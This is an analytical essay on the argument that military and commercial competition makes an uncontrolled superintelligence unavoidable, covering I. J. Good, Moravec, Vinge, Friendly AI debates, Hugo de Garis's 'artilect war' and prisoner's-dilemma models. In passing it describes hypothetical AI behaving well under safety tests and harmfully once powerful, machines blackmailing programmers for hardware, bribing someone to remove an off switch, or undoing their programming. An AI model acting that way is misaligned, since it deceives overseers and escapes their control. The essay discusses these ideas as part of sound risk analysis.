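# The argument that an arms race makes uncontrolled superintelligence impossible to prevent

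## What the argument says and where it came from

The inevitability argument is the claim that military and commercial competition guarantees that someone will build a superintelligent machine without effective constraints. If the claim is true, careful design by any one group is pointless, because a less careful rival will build the dangerous machine anyway.

Several writers put the argument forward in the 1990s and 2000s. No machine then came close to general human ability, so the dispute was mostly about what states, companies and researchers would be motivated to do once such a machine came within reach.

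A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Exceeding it in one task is not enough. A calculator multiplies better than any person, but as Sotala (2007) pointed out in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, no manager would hire one to train as an accountant.

An unconstrained AI is one whose builders have not given it goals or limits that reliably keep it from harming people, whether they tried and failed or never tried. It need not be malicious. Sotala compared the danger to people burning down a forest to build luxury housing, who have nothing against the animals. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave a reason to expect harm even from an indifferent system: more resources and a good defence against attack make a wide variety of goals easier to reach. They added that such a system could look benevolent during safety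 tests, while it was weak, and do great harm once it had power.

Friendly AI was the 2000s term for an AI whose own goals are designed to be good for humanity. Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by behaviour in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Under his definition, an AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world is Friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He ruled out methods that depend on keeping the AI stupid or feeding it false beliefs, because they would fail as it improved. Most people now call this kind of work alignment.

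Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sotala illustrated a fast takeoff with AIs that do their own hardware research and need two years to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of work in one year, the next model in six months, and the next in three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so on these assumptions speed would grow without limit within four years. No physical process would complete this series, but a few doublings would be enough for AI to far outpace human institutions. A takeoff may also be slow, and it may stay inside one project or spread across many.

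### The steps

In full, the argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans can build a superintelligence.
2. Many separate parties have the means to build one, or will have them.
3. Each party has reason to continue whatever the others do.
4. Constraints put a builder at a disadvantage, by slowing the work or weakening the system.
5. No authority can stop everyone.
6. One unconstrained superintelligence is enough for disaster.
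7. Therefore the care that any one group takes changes nothing.

The sixth premise is the least obvious, and Yudkowsky illustrated it by imagining a long series of AIs, each becoming superintelligent and running a community under its own rules. Most are good, a few withdraw from the world and can do as they like with their inhabitants, and eventually one is an aggressor. It overruns everybody who is not already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. Yudkowsky meant this as a case for having one well-designed system underneath all the others, and he did not think it made design futile. His exception for people with a strong protector leaves careful builders something to achieve even in a world with an aggressor.

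The conclusion depends on all six premises. If only one state or company could build a superintelligence, the outcome would depend on how careful that builder was. If each party would gladly stop as long as the others did, they would need only assurance that the others had stopped, which a treaty with inspections might provide. If constraints put a builder at no disadvantage, even a selfish one would adopt them, and a group that found out how to build them in could change the outcome by publishing the method.

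If an authority could stop everyone from building uncontrolled superintelligence, preventing it would become a political problem. That authority would not have to be a human government. Advocates of Friendly AI answered that the first superintelligence could itself prevent others. If disaster required more than one unconstrained machine, careful builders' machines might also keep a careless builder's machine in check.

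One premise is that humans can build a superintelligence. If this is false, there is no disaster to fear, but careful design is still pointless because there is nothing to design.

"Guarantees" is a strong word for an argument with six premises. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all six together 0.9⁶, or about 53%. To be 95% sure of all six, they would have to be more than 99% sure of each one. The argument also has a gap about timing, because the premises establish at most that somebody will eventually build an unconstrained superintelligence, while the conclusion requires it to arrive before a careful group's machine can do anything about it.

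### Three claims that often run together

People who discuss the argument tend to slide between three claims of different strength.

The weakest version of the argument concludes only that superintelligence will come. This follows if building one is possible, many parties could do it and have reason to continue, and nobody can stop them all. This version leaves open what the superintelligence will be like. The stronger claim, that an unconstrained superintelligence will come, also requires competition to put careful builders at a disadvantage, not just speed everyone up. It therefore depends mostly on how much constraints set back the builders who adopt them.

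The claim that careful work is useless goes further still. It is true only if the probability of disaster is the same whether or not a careful group does its work. A high probability of disaster does not establish this. If the probability is 95% when the group does nothing and 90% when it does its work, disaster is still very likely, but the group has removed five percentage points of risk, which is a great deal when everyone's life is at stake.

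A writer can be pessimistic about the race and still reject the claim that it makes uncontrolled superintelligence inevitable. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that forbidding an advance in automation only ensures that someone else gets it first, but he also thought people remain free to set the conditions under which the change begins.

### Precursors

The idea that machines might displace humanity is much older than the idea that competition makes this unstoppable. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, begins with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to become the dominant power on Earth and recommended destroying them all. This was the most drastic form of relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology judged too dangerous. Butler's proposal treated humanity as a single decision-maker.

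That assumption had gone by 1966, when Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which the United States and the Soviet Union build rival supercomputers in an arms race. One of the machines improves itself until it can take control of the planet. A writer named Cade made the same case as a forecast, which lukeprog quotes at length.

Cade expected political leaders to realize slowly that machines with superhuman thinking ability were possible. Building one would take a major national effort, and a nation that had built one would want to use it fully, which meant letting it make major policy decisions. A government could restrict the data it gave the machine, but then the machine would make worse political and economic decisions. If the government lifted the restrictions, it would in effect surrender control of the nation to the machine's judgment. Cade thought that any major nation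 under a superior and unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, and that this prospect alone guaranteed that someone would try to build one, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. The major nations would have to choose between handing control to "mechanical ministers" and being dominated by nations that had already done so. The process would end with the whole Earth under one supreme authority, an early version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent challenges to itself.

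Cade's version already contains most of the later argument, including the point that a safety measure reduces performance and that a rival will exploit the difference. But his version is narrower. He took only the attempt to be guaranteed, and attempts can fail. His contestants were a few great powers making large national efforts, which are much easier to watch than an open-ended crowd of laboratories. He feared dictatorship and did not mention extinction. The constraint in his dilemma is a limit on what the machine knows, so a machine with full information and well-chosen aims, which the Friendly AI advocates later hoped for, would not face that limit.

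Hans Moravec, a roboticist, reached a similar conclusion in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, for partly different reasons. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec grants that intelligent machines threaten our existence and that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competitive situations. He justifies rushing toward them anyway on the grounds that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". Sooner or later, he argues, a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit, the sun will expand or somebody will invade from the stars, and a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of coping.

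Rivalry between nations is not the only motive in this reasoning. A world government with no competitors would face the same asteroids, so a treaty that ended every arms race would not remove that reason to build capable machines. But most of these dangers are remote, and Moravec noted that the larger ones come less often. They give people a reason to build such machines at some point, but the argument still needs a competitor to explain why anyone would skip safety work to finish a year earlier.

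The most striking convert was I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1966) introduced the "intelligence explosion" in an essay that he first drafted in 1963 and that many authors date to 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He opened the essay by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also recognized the danger, writing that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

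For some years Good's answer to the danger was to prepare for it. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers and suggested a scheme for "press-button peace" that relied on computerized international cooperation. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained that switching off the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, pick ones who did not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

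In 1998 Good gave up on this. The filmmaker James Barrat learned of the change from a biographical note that Good had written for an award ceremony. Barrat received a copy when he visited Good's former assistant while researching his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, also by Barrat, reports that Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared humanity to lemmings.

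The note shows that Good, who had thought about these machines for four decades and had once looked to international cooperation for help, came to see international competition as the decisive obstacle. But it contains no argument beyond that one clause, and Good did not explain why cooperation would fail or whether better design might still improve the odds. The note also could not have done much to spread the view in the 2000s, because nobody read it aloud at the ceremony and Barrat believed that only the assistant had known it existed.

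### Supporters and opponents in the 2000s

The most elaborate version of the argument is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's scenario of an "artilect war" over whether to build godlike machines. Parts of the argument were much more widely accepted. Shulman and Armstrong list authors who expected an intelligence explosion this century, including Moravec, Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and others who saw a nontrivial risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, including Bostrom, the judge Richard Posner and the astronomer Martin Rees. Someone can hold either belief and still think that precautions could help. The philosopher David Chalmers, who is on both lists, doubted even that superintelligence was inevitable, because humanity might be able to produce an intelligence explosion and choose to restrict or slow the work.

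Shulman and Armstrong set out the competitive premises, arguing that an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of being first would go to one party. This creates a collective action problem wherever a builder can trade safety for speed, and the powers most careless about risk are more likely to lead. Shulman and Armstrong still thought it very probable that developers could avoid accidents if they had plenty of time and a centralized effort, and they asked whether states could agree to create those conditions.

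The advocates of Friendly AI were the best-known opponents of the argument, but they accepted part of it. Sotala objected to building AIs only as advisers because a company or nation that lets its AI act alone will react faster than a rival that waits for human decisions. Sotala expected that somebody would eventually build an AI without that limit, and that it would dominate the harmless one. Sotala took this as a reason to work on an AI's goals, since good goals need not weaken it as external limits do. A reader who commented on the essay, having learned of the subject only the previous afternoon, concluded instead that the technology's existence would lead to its "unbridled evolution" whatever anyone did. The same reader then suggested a way to avoid this, in which the defense department would get 10 to 20 years ahead and its AI would stand guard over everyone else's.

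The Singularity Institute based its work on the belief that design could matter. Bailey (2007), reporting on the institute's San Francisco conference in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, described the institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI that eventually appeared would be friendly to humans. Bostrom (2002) likewise wrote in *Existential Risks* that how people deal with machine intelligence and other radical technologies may well determine whether humanity has a future. This contradicts the claim that careful work is useless, but leaves open who has to be careful.

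Others rejected both the fatalism and the institute's plan. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI critique*, agreed that well-meaning researchers would not get to choose the values of the most powerful AIs. Corporations would build in the pursuit of profit, and governments the pursuit of political and military power. But he concluded that a strong public movement could force them to do otherwise through regulation, which in effect rejects the premise that the dangerous projects can't be stopped by any authority. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputed the step from one careless project to disaster. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he reconstructed the reasoning that if someone builds an advanced general AI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably improve itself very fast, and the result will probably have values that leave no room for people. Goertzel granted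 that the reasoning makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises, but he did not accept them.

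## De Garis's artilect war

Earlier writers had mostly argued only that rivalry would bring superintelligent machines into existence. Hugo de Garis also described how the prospect of such machines would lead to war. He called a machine vastly more intelligent than humans an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He called the people who want to build artilects Cosmists and the people who want to stop them Terrans. He expected the two groups to fight a war late in this century that would kill billions.

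### A brain builder who raised the alarm

De Garis is an Australian who studied mathematics and theoretical physics and later took a doctorate in artificial intelligence in Brussels. He specialised in evolving neural circuits on chips whose wiring is set by a string of bits. He generated many such strings, measured how well each resulting circuit did its task, copied the better strings with random mutations, and discarded the rest. After enough rounds the circuits worked, although he usually didn't know how. He planned to join huge numbers of them into an artificial brain, and worked on this in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China until he retired in 2010.

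De Garis both hoped and feared that his work would lead to artilects. In *The Artilect War* (De Garis, 2001), the manuscript of his later book, he called himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. He thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if humanity never built artilects. But the Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath" (his word for deaths in the billions). In an essay from the same year, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he wrote that human extinction would be a lesser tragedy than the failure to create artilects. He continued his research because he expected brain-like computers to be too useful to suppress for the next 30 years or so.

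Ben Goertzel, a colleague of de Garis, had trouble accepting this. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel compared him with Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, two technologists who warned about AI while working on things only indirectly related to it. He called de Garis "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" by comparison, because de Garis was building the very thing he said might destroy the world. The belief that somebody will build a dangerous machine anyway is a convenient excuse for building it. But de Garis's own case also supports part of his scenario, since it shows that a competent researcher can take the danger seriously and keep building.

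De Garis developed the scenario over about a decade. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarized de Garis's *Wired* interview, which already included the two camps, the Cosmists' flight into space, and the Terrans' pursuit. Finney noted that Moravec had also imagined intelligent machines moving into space but had expected them to leave Earth alone for some time, while de Garis expected violence much sooner. The 2001 manuscript added the politics that would drive the Cosmists off the planet. The book came out in 2005, and Nason's interview page *Hugo de Garis* lists a Chinese version from 2007. In 2008 de Garis condensed the scenario into a conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, in which the war begins on Earth with a Terran first strike.

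### From household robots to gigadeath

The manuscript's scenario begins with household robots that clean, teach children and keep people company. Owners replace them with smarter ones every few years, as they do with personal computers, and some notice that the gap in intelligence between the robots and themselves is shrinking. The economic momentum argument is that by then the industry supports much of the world economy, and the executives and politicians who depend on it will fight to keep it. De Garis also described "creeping Cosmism", in which nearly every institution wants its computers to be just a little smarter to solve its next problem, so the machines can approach human level without anyone deciding that they should.

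He thought military momentum would be stronger still. The United States and China would be rivals for decades, and neither defence ministry could risk letting the other build smarter robot soldiers or war-planning computers. Many writers have made this point, but de Garis was more original in explaining how a military programme would survive public opposition. Protest might slow or even stop commercial development, but governments would respond to protests against weapons research by making it more secret. A Terran who sabotaged a weapons lab would be tried for treason, and a Cosmist would take over the job. Alarmed researchers would resign, leaving a staff that was more Cosmist on average. The labs would start to prefer applicants with Cosmist views, and Cosmists under pressure in civilian jobs would move to the weapons labs for protection.

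This process would remove caution where it was most needed, and it could happen in any secret programme whose insiders can see a danger. De Garis did not mention that people who resign take their knowledge with them and that some of them talk, which works against this process.

De Garis expected public alarm to come next. People would get used to clever machines and tolerate them until something went wrong. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, soldier robots might get out of control, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for more hardware. Terran groups would sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs. After one or more bad incidents, the United Nations would try to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries would resist. Japan, for example, might refuse because its standard of living would fall if China or Korea ignored the ban and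 took its customers. But further incidents would weaken this resistance, and in time "probably every country" would adopt Terran policies. De Garis considered this the most probable course of events.

The committed Cosmists would then go underground or move to countries with lax policing. De Garis labelled everything from this point on as speculation. The Cosmists, who would include some of the richest and most brilliant people alive, would form a secret society to set up a colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. A few hundred people would be enough. The society would test recruits for loyalty, perhaps by slipping them truth drugs. On the asteroid they would build artilects and a weapon small enough to hide, such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroy human brains. When the Terrans found out, the two sides would threaten each other with annihilation,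 much as the United States and the Soviet Union had done. If war broke out and the Cosmists lost, a new secret society would form a few decades later and learn from their mistakes, and this might happen several times "until eventually the Cosmists win".

In the 2008 paper, De Garis argued that the Terrans would have to strike before any artilects existed, rather than wait for a discovery on an asteroid, because they could win a war against Cosmists but not against artilects. They would seize control of a world government, which he now thought likely to exist by mid-century, and start killing Cosmists and "Cyborgs", people who add machine parts to their own brains. The Cosmists would have expected this and armed themselves. This is the standard logic of preventive war, in which a side that expects to become weaker has a reason to attack early and its opponent has a reason to prepare.

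Both versions require a slow takeoff. In the manuscript, de Garis defined the "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the start of explosive growth. He thought the public would need 5 to 10 years to organize. If the climbing time was shorter than about five years, there would be no debate and no artilect war, though there might be a war between humans and artilects that humans had no chance of winning. He expected the climbing time to be at least ten years and probably decades.

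### Why he thought careful design could not help

De Garis based his case against the possibility of safe design on his own work. The human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between its cells, and he believed that engineers would have to evolve something so complex because they could never work out the wiring by hand. Evolution only needs a score for how well each circuit performs, so it can produce circuits more complex than any human could design or understand. De Garis called this "complexity independence" and considered it the great strength of his method, but it also meant that the builder could not predict what the finished system would do. Someone might, with much tedious work, analyse a single module after it had evolved, but this would not tell them how to design the next one, and joining many modules made the problem far worse.

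De Garis concluded that nobody could predict how an artilect would feel about people or put a realistic number on the risk. Manufacturers could test early models in the factory, but a machine with human-level or greater intelligence might improve itself explosively during a test, so testing it could cause a disaster.

Readers of his website asked whether builders could give artilects something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which stop the robots in Asimov's stories from harming people. De Garis replied that artilects would have to keep evolving to become more intelligent, and random mutations would change the circuits that held the rules. He added that a smart enough artilect could undo its programming. He also rejected an off switch, because destroying a network of machines that the economy relied on might do terrible damage, and a clever machine could bribe somebody to remove the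 switch, perhaps with a cure for cancer. He remained hostile to Friendly AI. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he published an essay that called the Singularity Institute, and transhumanists in general, delusional about machines beyond human level. His first argument, which he named "The Tail Wagging The Dog", was against the belief that people could make such machines friendly.

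De Garis was wrong about the method. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, but their builders calculate how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors, rather than relying on random mutation. His main worry still applies, because the builders select for good performance without specifying how the network achieves it, and they cannot predict its behaviour from its structure. The objection about mutations applies less well, because a trained network does not mutate on its own. Further training may well damage its safeguards, but the builders can check for damage before they release it.

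People can also influence a system without being able to predict it in detail. They bred dogs to be gentle without knowing anything about the wiring of a dog's brain. De Garis could have made harmlessness part of the score that his circuits had to achieve. However, a score only measures behaviour under test, and a machine might behave differently once it had more power, which is the danger Shulman and Armstrong described. This makes safe design difficult and its results uncertain, but better tests and scores could still lower the risk.

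Being able to undo its programming would not by itself give an artilect a motive to do so. It would have a reason to delete a rule that blocked what it otherwise wanted. But if it wanted people to do well, it would have a reason to keep that goal, since deleting it would make that outcome less likely. The Friendly AI advocates were hoping for a machine with this kind of goal. De Garis's reply to Asimov does not rule out such a machine, although nobody had shown him how to build one.

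De Garis also set a safety standard that no design could meet. His Terrans accept only zero risk, which requires never building an artilect. But if others are building artilects anyway, the relevant comparison for a careful group is between a higher risk and a lower one.

### Eight ways out

De Garis wrote that he lay awake looking for a realistic way to avoid gigadeath. In the manuscript he listed eight possibilities and explained why he did not believe in any of them.

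| Way out | De Garis's objection |
|---|---|
| The Terrans kill a few million Cosmists early, before they can organize | Cosmists will see the artilects coming first, and both sides will have time to prepare |
| People get used to the artilects, which ignore them and leave the planet | This is plausible, but artilects could turn on people at any moment, and Terran leaders would not accept the risk |
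| Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out | Die-hards would carry on after any setback, and a few hundred could build artilects |
| Everyone becomes a cyborg, so there are no Terrans left | Millions would refuse, countries would change at different speeds, and the mixture would increase Terran fear |
| The Cosmists escape to deep space and die there | They would plan too well to die through their own mistakes, and the Terrans would hunt them down |
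| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which leave the solar system | Billions of Terrans have more brainpower than one colony and would catch the fleeing ship |
| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which die out or kill each other | The Terrans would not gamble on it |
| Much more advanced artilects from elsewhere destroy the new ones | They would care more about the new artilects than about people |

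These objections are weaker than de Garis's conclusion. He called the second possibility "definitely" plausible and said the sixth "might just be the one that happens". Yet in his essay from the same year he saw no way out of the war, "so relentless is the logic".

The objections also conflict with each other. To explain why Cosmism cannot die out, de Garis must assume that a few hundred people could build artilects despite everyone else's opposition, but to explain why the Cosmists cannot get away, he must assume that everyone else could find and stop them. Either side might win a particular contest, but then the outcome is uncertain, and in some possible outcomes nobody builds artilects. Several of his objections amount to saying that the Terrans would refuse to take a chance, which is a reason to expect a fight but not a Cosmist victory. The list also omits the possibility that the builders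 make an artilect safe, which the Singularity Institute was hoping for at the time.

The cyborg option probably had the best-known supporter in Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines. He and de Garis discussed the future of artilects in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*. In the 2008 paper, de Garis described Kurzweil as the optimist and himself as the pessimist. They agreed that such machines were coming but disagreed about whether this would be good for humanity.

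De Garis doubted that merging with machines would prevent a conflict, partly because of a calculation. He estimated that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second. A few cubic centimetres of matter contain almost 10²⁴ atoms, and if each atom stored one bit and could switch 10¹⁵ times per second, they could process 10³⁹ bits per second, or 10²³ times as many as the brain. A person with such an implant would be an "artilect in human disguise", and the human part would hardly matter. This calculation assumes a technology that nobody has, and a more modest implant would not exceed the brain's capacity by so much. He also argued, independently of the calculation, that merging would prevent a conflict only if nearly everyone did it at about the same speed, and he was probably right that many people would refuse.

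### An unstoppable rise and a worldwide ban

De Garis described the rise of the artilect as unstoppable, but he also predicted that almost every country would stop it. These claims can fit together, but they don't help the argument from an arms race, because competition in his scenario explains why the necessary knowledge exists but not why anyone finally uses it to build artilects. Competition between companies and states first brings the technology close to human level. Then the incidents frighten everybody, and the competitors give up. A secret society finally builds the artilects. It has no customers to win and no rival state to deter, and its members act out of something close to religious faith.

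He also never explained how the weapons labs would be shut down. If military momentum is as strong as he claimed, a secret government lab should build an artilect long before a colony on an asteroid does. And if a few bad incidents are enough to shut the labs down, then military momentum is not unstoppable.

The last step depends on Cosmists trying again and again. If each secret attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and enough attempts would make success almost certain. But de Garis expected the suppression to become "even more draconian and murderous" after a war that the Terrans won. If each failure halved the next group's chances, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of at least one success would never exceed about 19%. His prediction that the Cosmists eventually win therefore assumes that the Terrans do not get much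 better at stopping them.

De Garis's own wording was often more careful than the word "unstoppable" suggests. In the essay he called the rise of the artilect "probably" inevitable, and in the manuscript he found it hard to imagine what could stop it "unless some mass political movement is formed". When a critic accused him of hypocrisy, he explained that the outcry would have to be universal and politically powerful, create a police state that could search the homes of suspected Cosmists, and overcome the economic and military interests in favour of the research. These conditions are very demanding, and many people would consider a permanent police state a disaster in itself, but humanity could meet them. De Garis was therefore describing a choice. He wrote the book to give people that choice while there was still time, which would make little sense if the outcome were already settled.

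### The death toll and the votes

Two pieces of weak evidence support the most dramatic parts of the scenario. De Garis got the figure of billions of deaths by plotting the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million) on a graph in the 2008 paper, then extending the curve to the late 21st century.

A steady exponential curve from 1 million deaths in 1815 to between 50 and 100 million in 1945 reaches between 4 billion and 17 billion in 2090. The upper figure is about twice the number of people now alive, so the curve can't be a law of nature. The curve also depends on which wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed 20 million people or more in the mid-19th century, which would put it far above de Garis's line. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. At most, the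 graph suggests how many people might die in another war on the largest scale. It gives no reason to expect such a war, or to think that artilects would cause it. Billions of deaths are conceivable simply because the nuclear powers already have weapons that could kill on that scale.

De Garis's other evidence comes from a show of hands at the end of his talks, when he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10% to vote yes, but the votes usually split about 50/50, or 60/40 in one direction or the other. He concluded that the issue would divide humanity almost evenly and that this would make the war more bitter.

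But people who go to a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of humanity, and they voted just after an enthusiast had described what the machines might become. De Garis himself doubted the result. In the manuscript he predicted that most people would side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is a powerful emotion.

Surveys from 2026 fit this prediction better than they fit the votes. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both polls covered only the United States, and neither included de Garis's question.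 Someone could think AI is moving too fast and still want humanity to build a superintelligence one day, or worry about extinction and still consider the risk worth taking. But the polls do suggest that the public is not evenly split, and a lopsided public makes a ban more likely and a war between two equal camps less likely.

### His forecasts in 2026

De Garis correctly predicted the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2001, when many Americans still thought of China mainly as a poor country with cheap labour, he expected it to become the main competitor of the United States in intelligent machines and to reach world class in science within a few decades. Both governments now treat AI as a strategic technology. The United States, for example, now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even when the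 chips never enter China (described by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026).

De Garis was less accurate about who would build the machines. He expected national research labs to be a decade or more ahead of what the public could see, and military research to spill over later into commercial products. The most capable models of 2026 come from companies, which sell them to the public within months and count armed forces among their customers, so public opinion and company policy matter more than they do in his scenario. In one case, though, the military has turned against a supplier that wanted limits, much as the weapons labs in his scenario hire only believers. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, that the Pentagon had designated the AI company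 Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

De Garis imagined that by about 2011 millions of people would own household robots that "talk quite well". Conversational machines came about a decade later, on phones and computers, and robots still do little housework. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. But people do buy as he described, replacing each model with a smarter one as soon as it appears, and many have begun to ask how smart the models will get.

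His largest error was about time. In 2001 he thought it would take at least 50 years "to even begin to make real achievements" in artificial brains, and he doubted that machines would reach human intelligence by then. Only 25 years later, in September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He also expected builders to need detailed knowledge of the human brain, microscopic robots to get it, and memory chips that stored one bit per atom by 2020. None of these things exists, and AI advanced without them. His own approach did not get far. In 2001 he planned an artificial brain of a billion neurons within about four years, but in 2008 he was starting a four-year project to build one out of 15,000 evolved modules.

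The error about timing damages the scenario more than the others do. De Garis expected the climbing time to start no earlier than 2030, about ten years after true nanotechnology, and he thought space travel would by then be cheap enough for the Cosmists to leave Earth. The first signs of machine intelligence have come early, but nobody can yet live on an asteroid or hide a laboratory there. If machines pass human level in the next several years, the Cosmists will have nowhere to go, and the public may not get the decades of debate he expected.

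De Garis wanted the debate over whether humanity should remain the dominant species to be under way by 2010, but it was slow to start. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, mentioned his belief that the issue would be mainstream by 2014, partly because of a Hollywood film. When AI did become an election issue in the United States, it was mostly for other reasons. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

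In June 2026, De Garis gave a 90-minute interview to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that people will not be able to control superintelligent machines. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, De Garis is still torn between admiration for what artilects could become and fear of what they could do. Current AI systems impress him so much that he regards them as something close to intellectual company. Even so, he is not confident that people could keep self-improving machines under control for good.

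## Why each competitor would keep building

In de Garis's scenario, competition drives most of the technology's development, and a zealous secret society completes it. The inevitability argument relies on competition alone, so it requires each party to have a reason to continue whatever the others do. Vinge briefly made the case for this in 1993. He wrote that if greater-than-human intelligence is possible, it will come, and that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages, he argued, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

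The claim that someone else would build a banned technology is easy to accept when only one country bans it. It is harder to accept when all governments are afraid of the technology, because it is not obvious who would still build it. A government might break a common ban because it wanted the advantage or expected another government to break the ban. It might also fail to find a private group working in secret.

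Vinge called the change an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness, but he still thought that people could set the initial conditions. He compared the change to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that people may not know which nudge is right.

David Chalmers heard similar reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, when they discussed whether the American government might try to prevent AI of human level or beyond because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers noted the assumption that an American superintelligence would be risky from the US government's standpoint, but a Chinese one would be far riskier. He described the conversation in a footnote to *The Singularity* (2010), which Brian Tomasik quotes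 in full in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013).

A discussion with cadets is weak evidence about what a government will do, but the prediction has held up so far. In September 2026 the Greek news site InfoCom reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* that President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China could then get ahead. His AI adviser David Sacks took the same position.

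### A game with two builders

A simple game shows when this reasoning works. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose whether to build a superintelligence or stop, without knowing the other's choice. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each gets 1. The numbers are invented and stand for how much each government values the outcome.

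| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Country A does better by building in both columns. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's decision to build adds 1 to its own payoff and takes 3 away from the other's. Trust does not help, because a country that knew its rival had stopped would still build.

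The economist James Miller applied the prisoner's dilemma to superintelligence in his book *Singularity Rising*, and posted the passage in the online discussion of Tomasik's essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. Miller's rival nations understand that rushing could produce a machine that destroys the world. They desperately want an agreement, but their incentives prevent one. In one of his scenarios, an American president considers proposing that the United States and China monitor each other's programmes. The president then realizes that each side would show the other a fake programme while continuing the real one in secret, and orders the generals to proceed quickly.

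Another participant in the discussion answered that many real situations are repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which a country that cheats faces the consequences in later rounds. Suppose each round has a probability d of being followed by another. If both countries stop in every round, each gets 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − d). A country that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, because its rival no longer trusts it, for an expected total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Cheating gives a higher total only if d is below one third. If d is above one third, two selfish countries can keep an agreement that they would break in a single round.

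But a superintelligence might end the repeated game. A country that expects to win permanently by cheating once has no reason to fear what its rival will do afterwards. Repetition therefore helps most while the competitors are still taking small steps that the others can see and respond to.

### When a builder may lose control

The game so far leaves out the danger of losing control. Let q be the chance that a builder keeps control of what it builds, and suppose a builder that loses control gets nothing. Building is then worth 4q on average if the rival stops and q if the rival also builds. Stopping is still worth 3 if the rival also stops and 0 if the rival builds.

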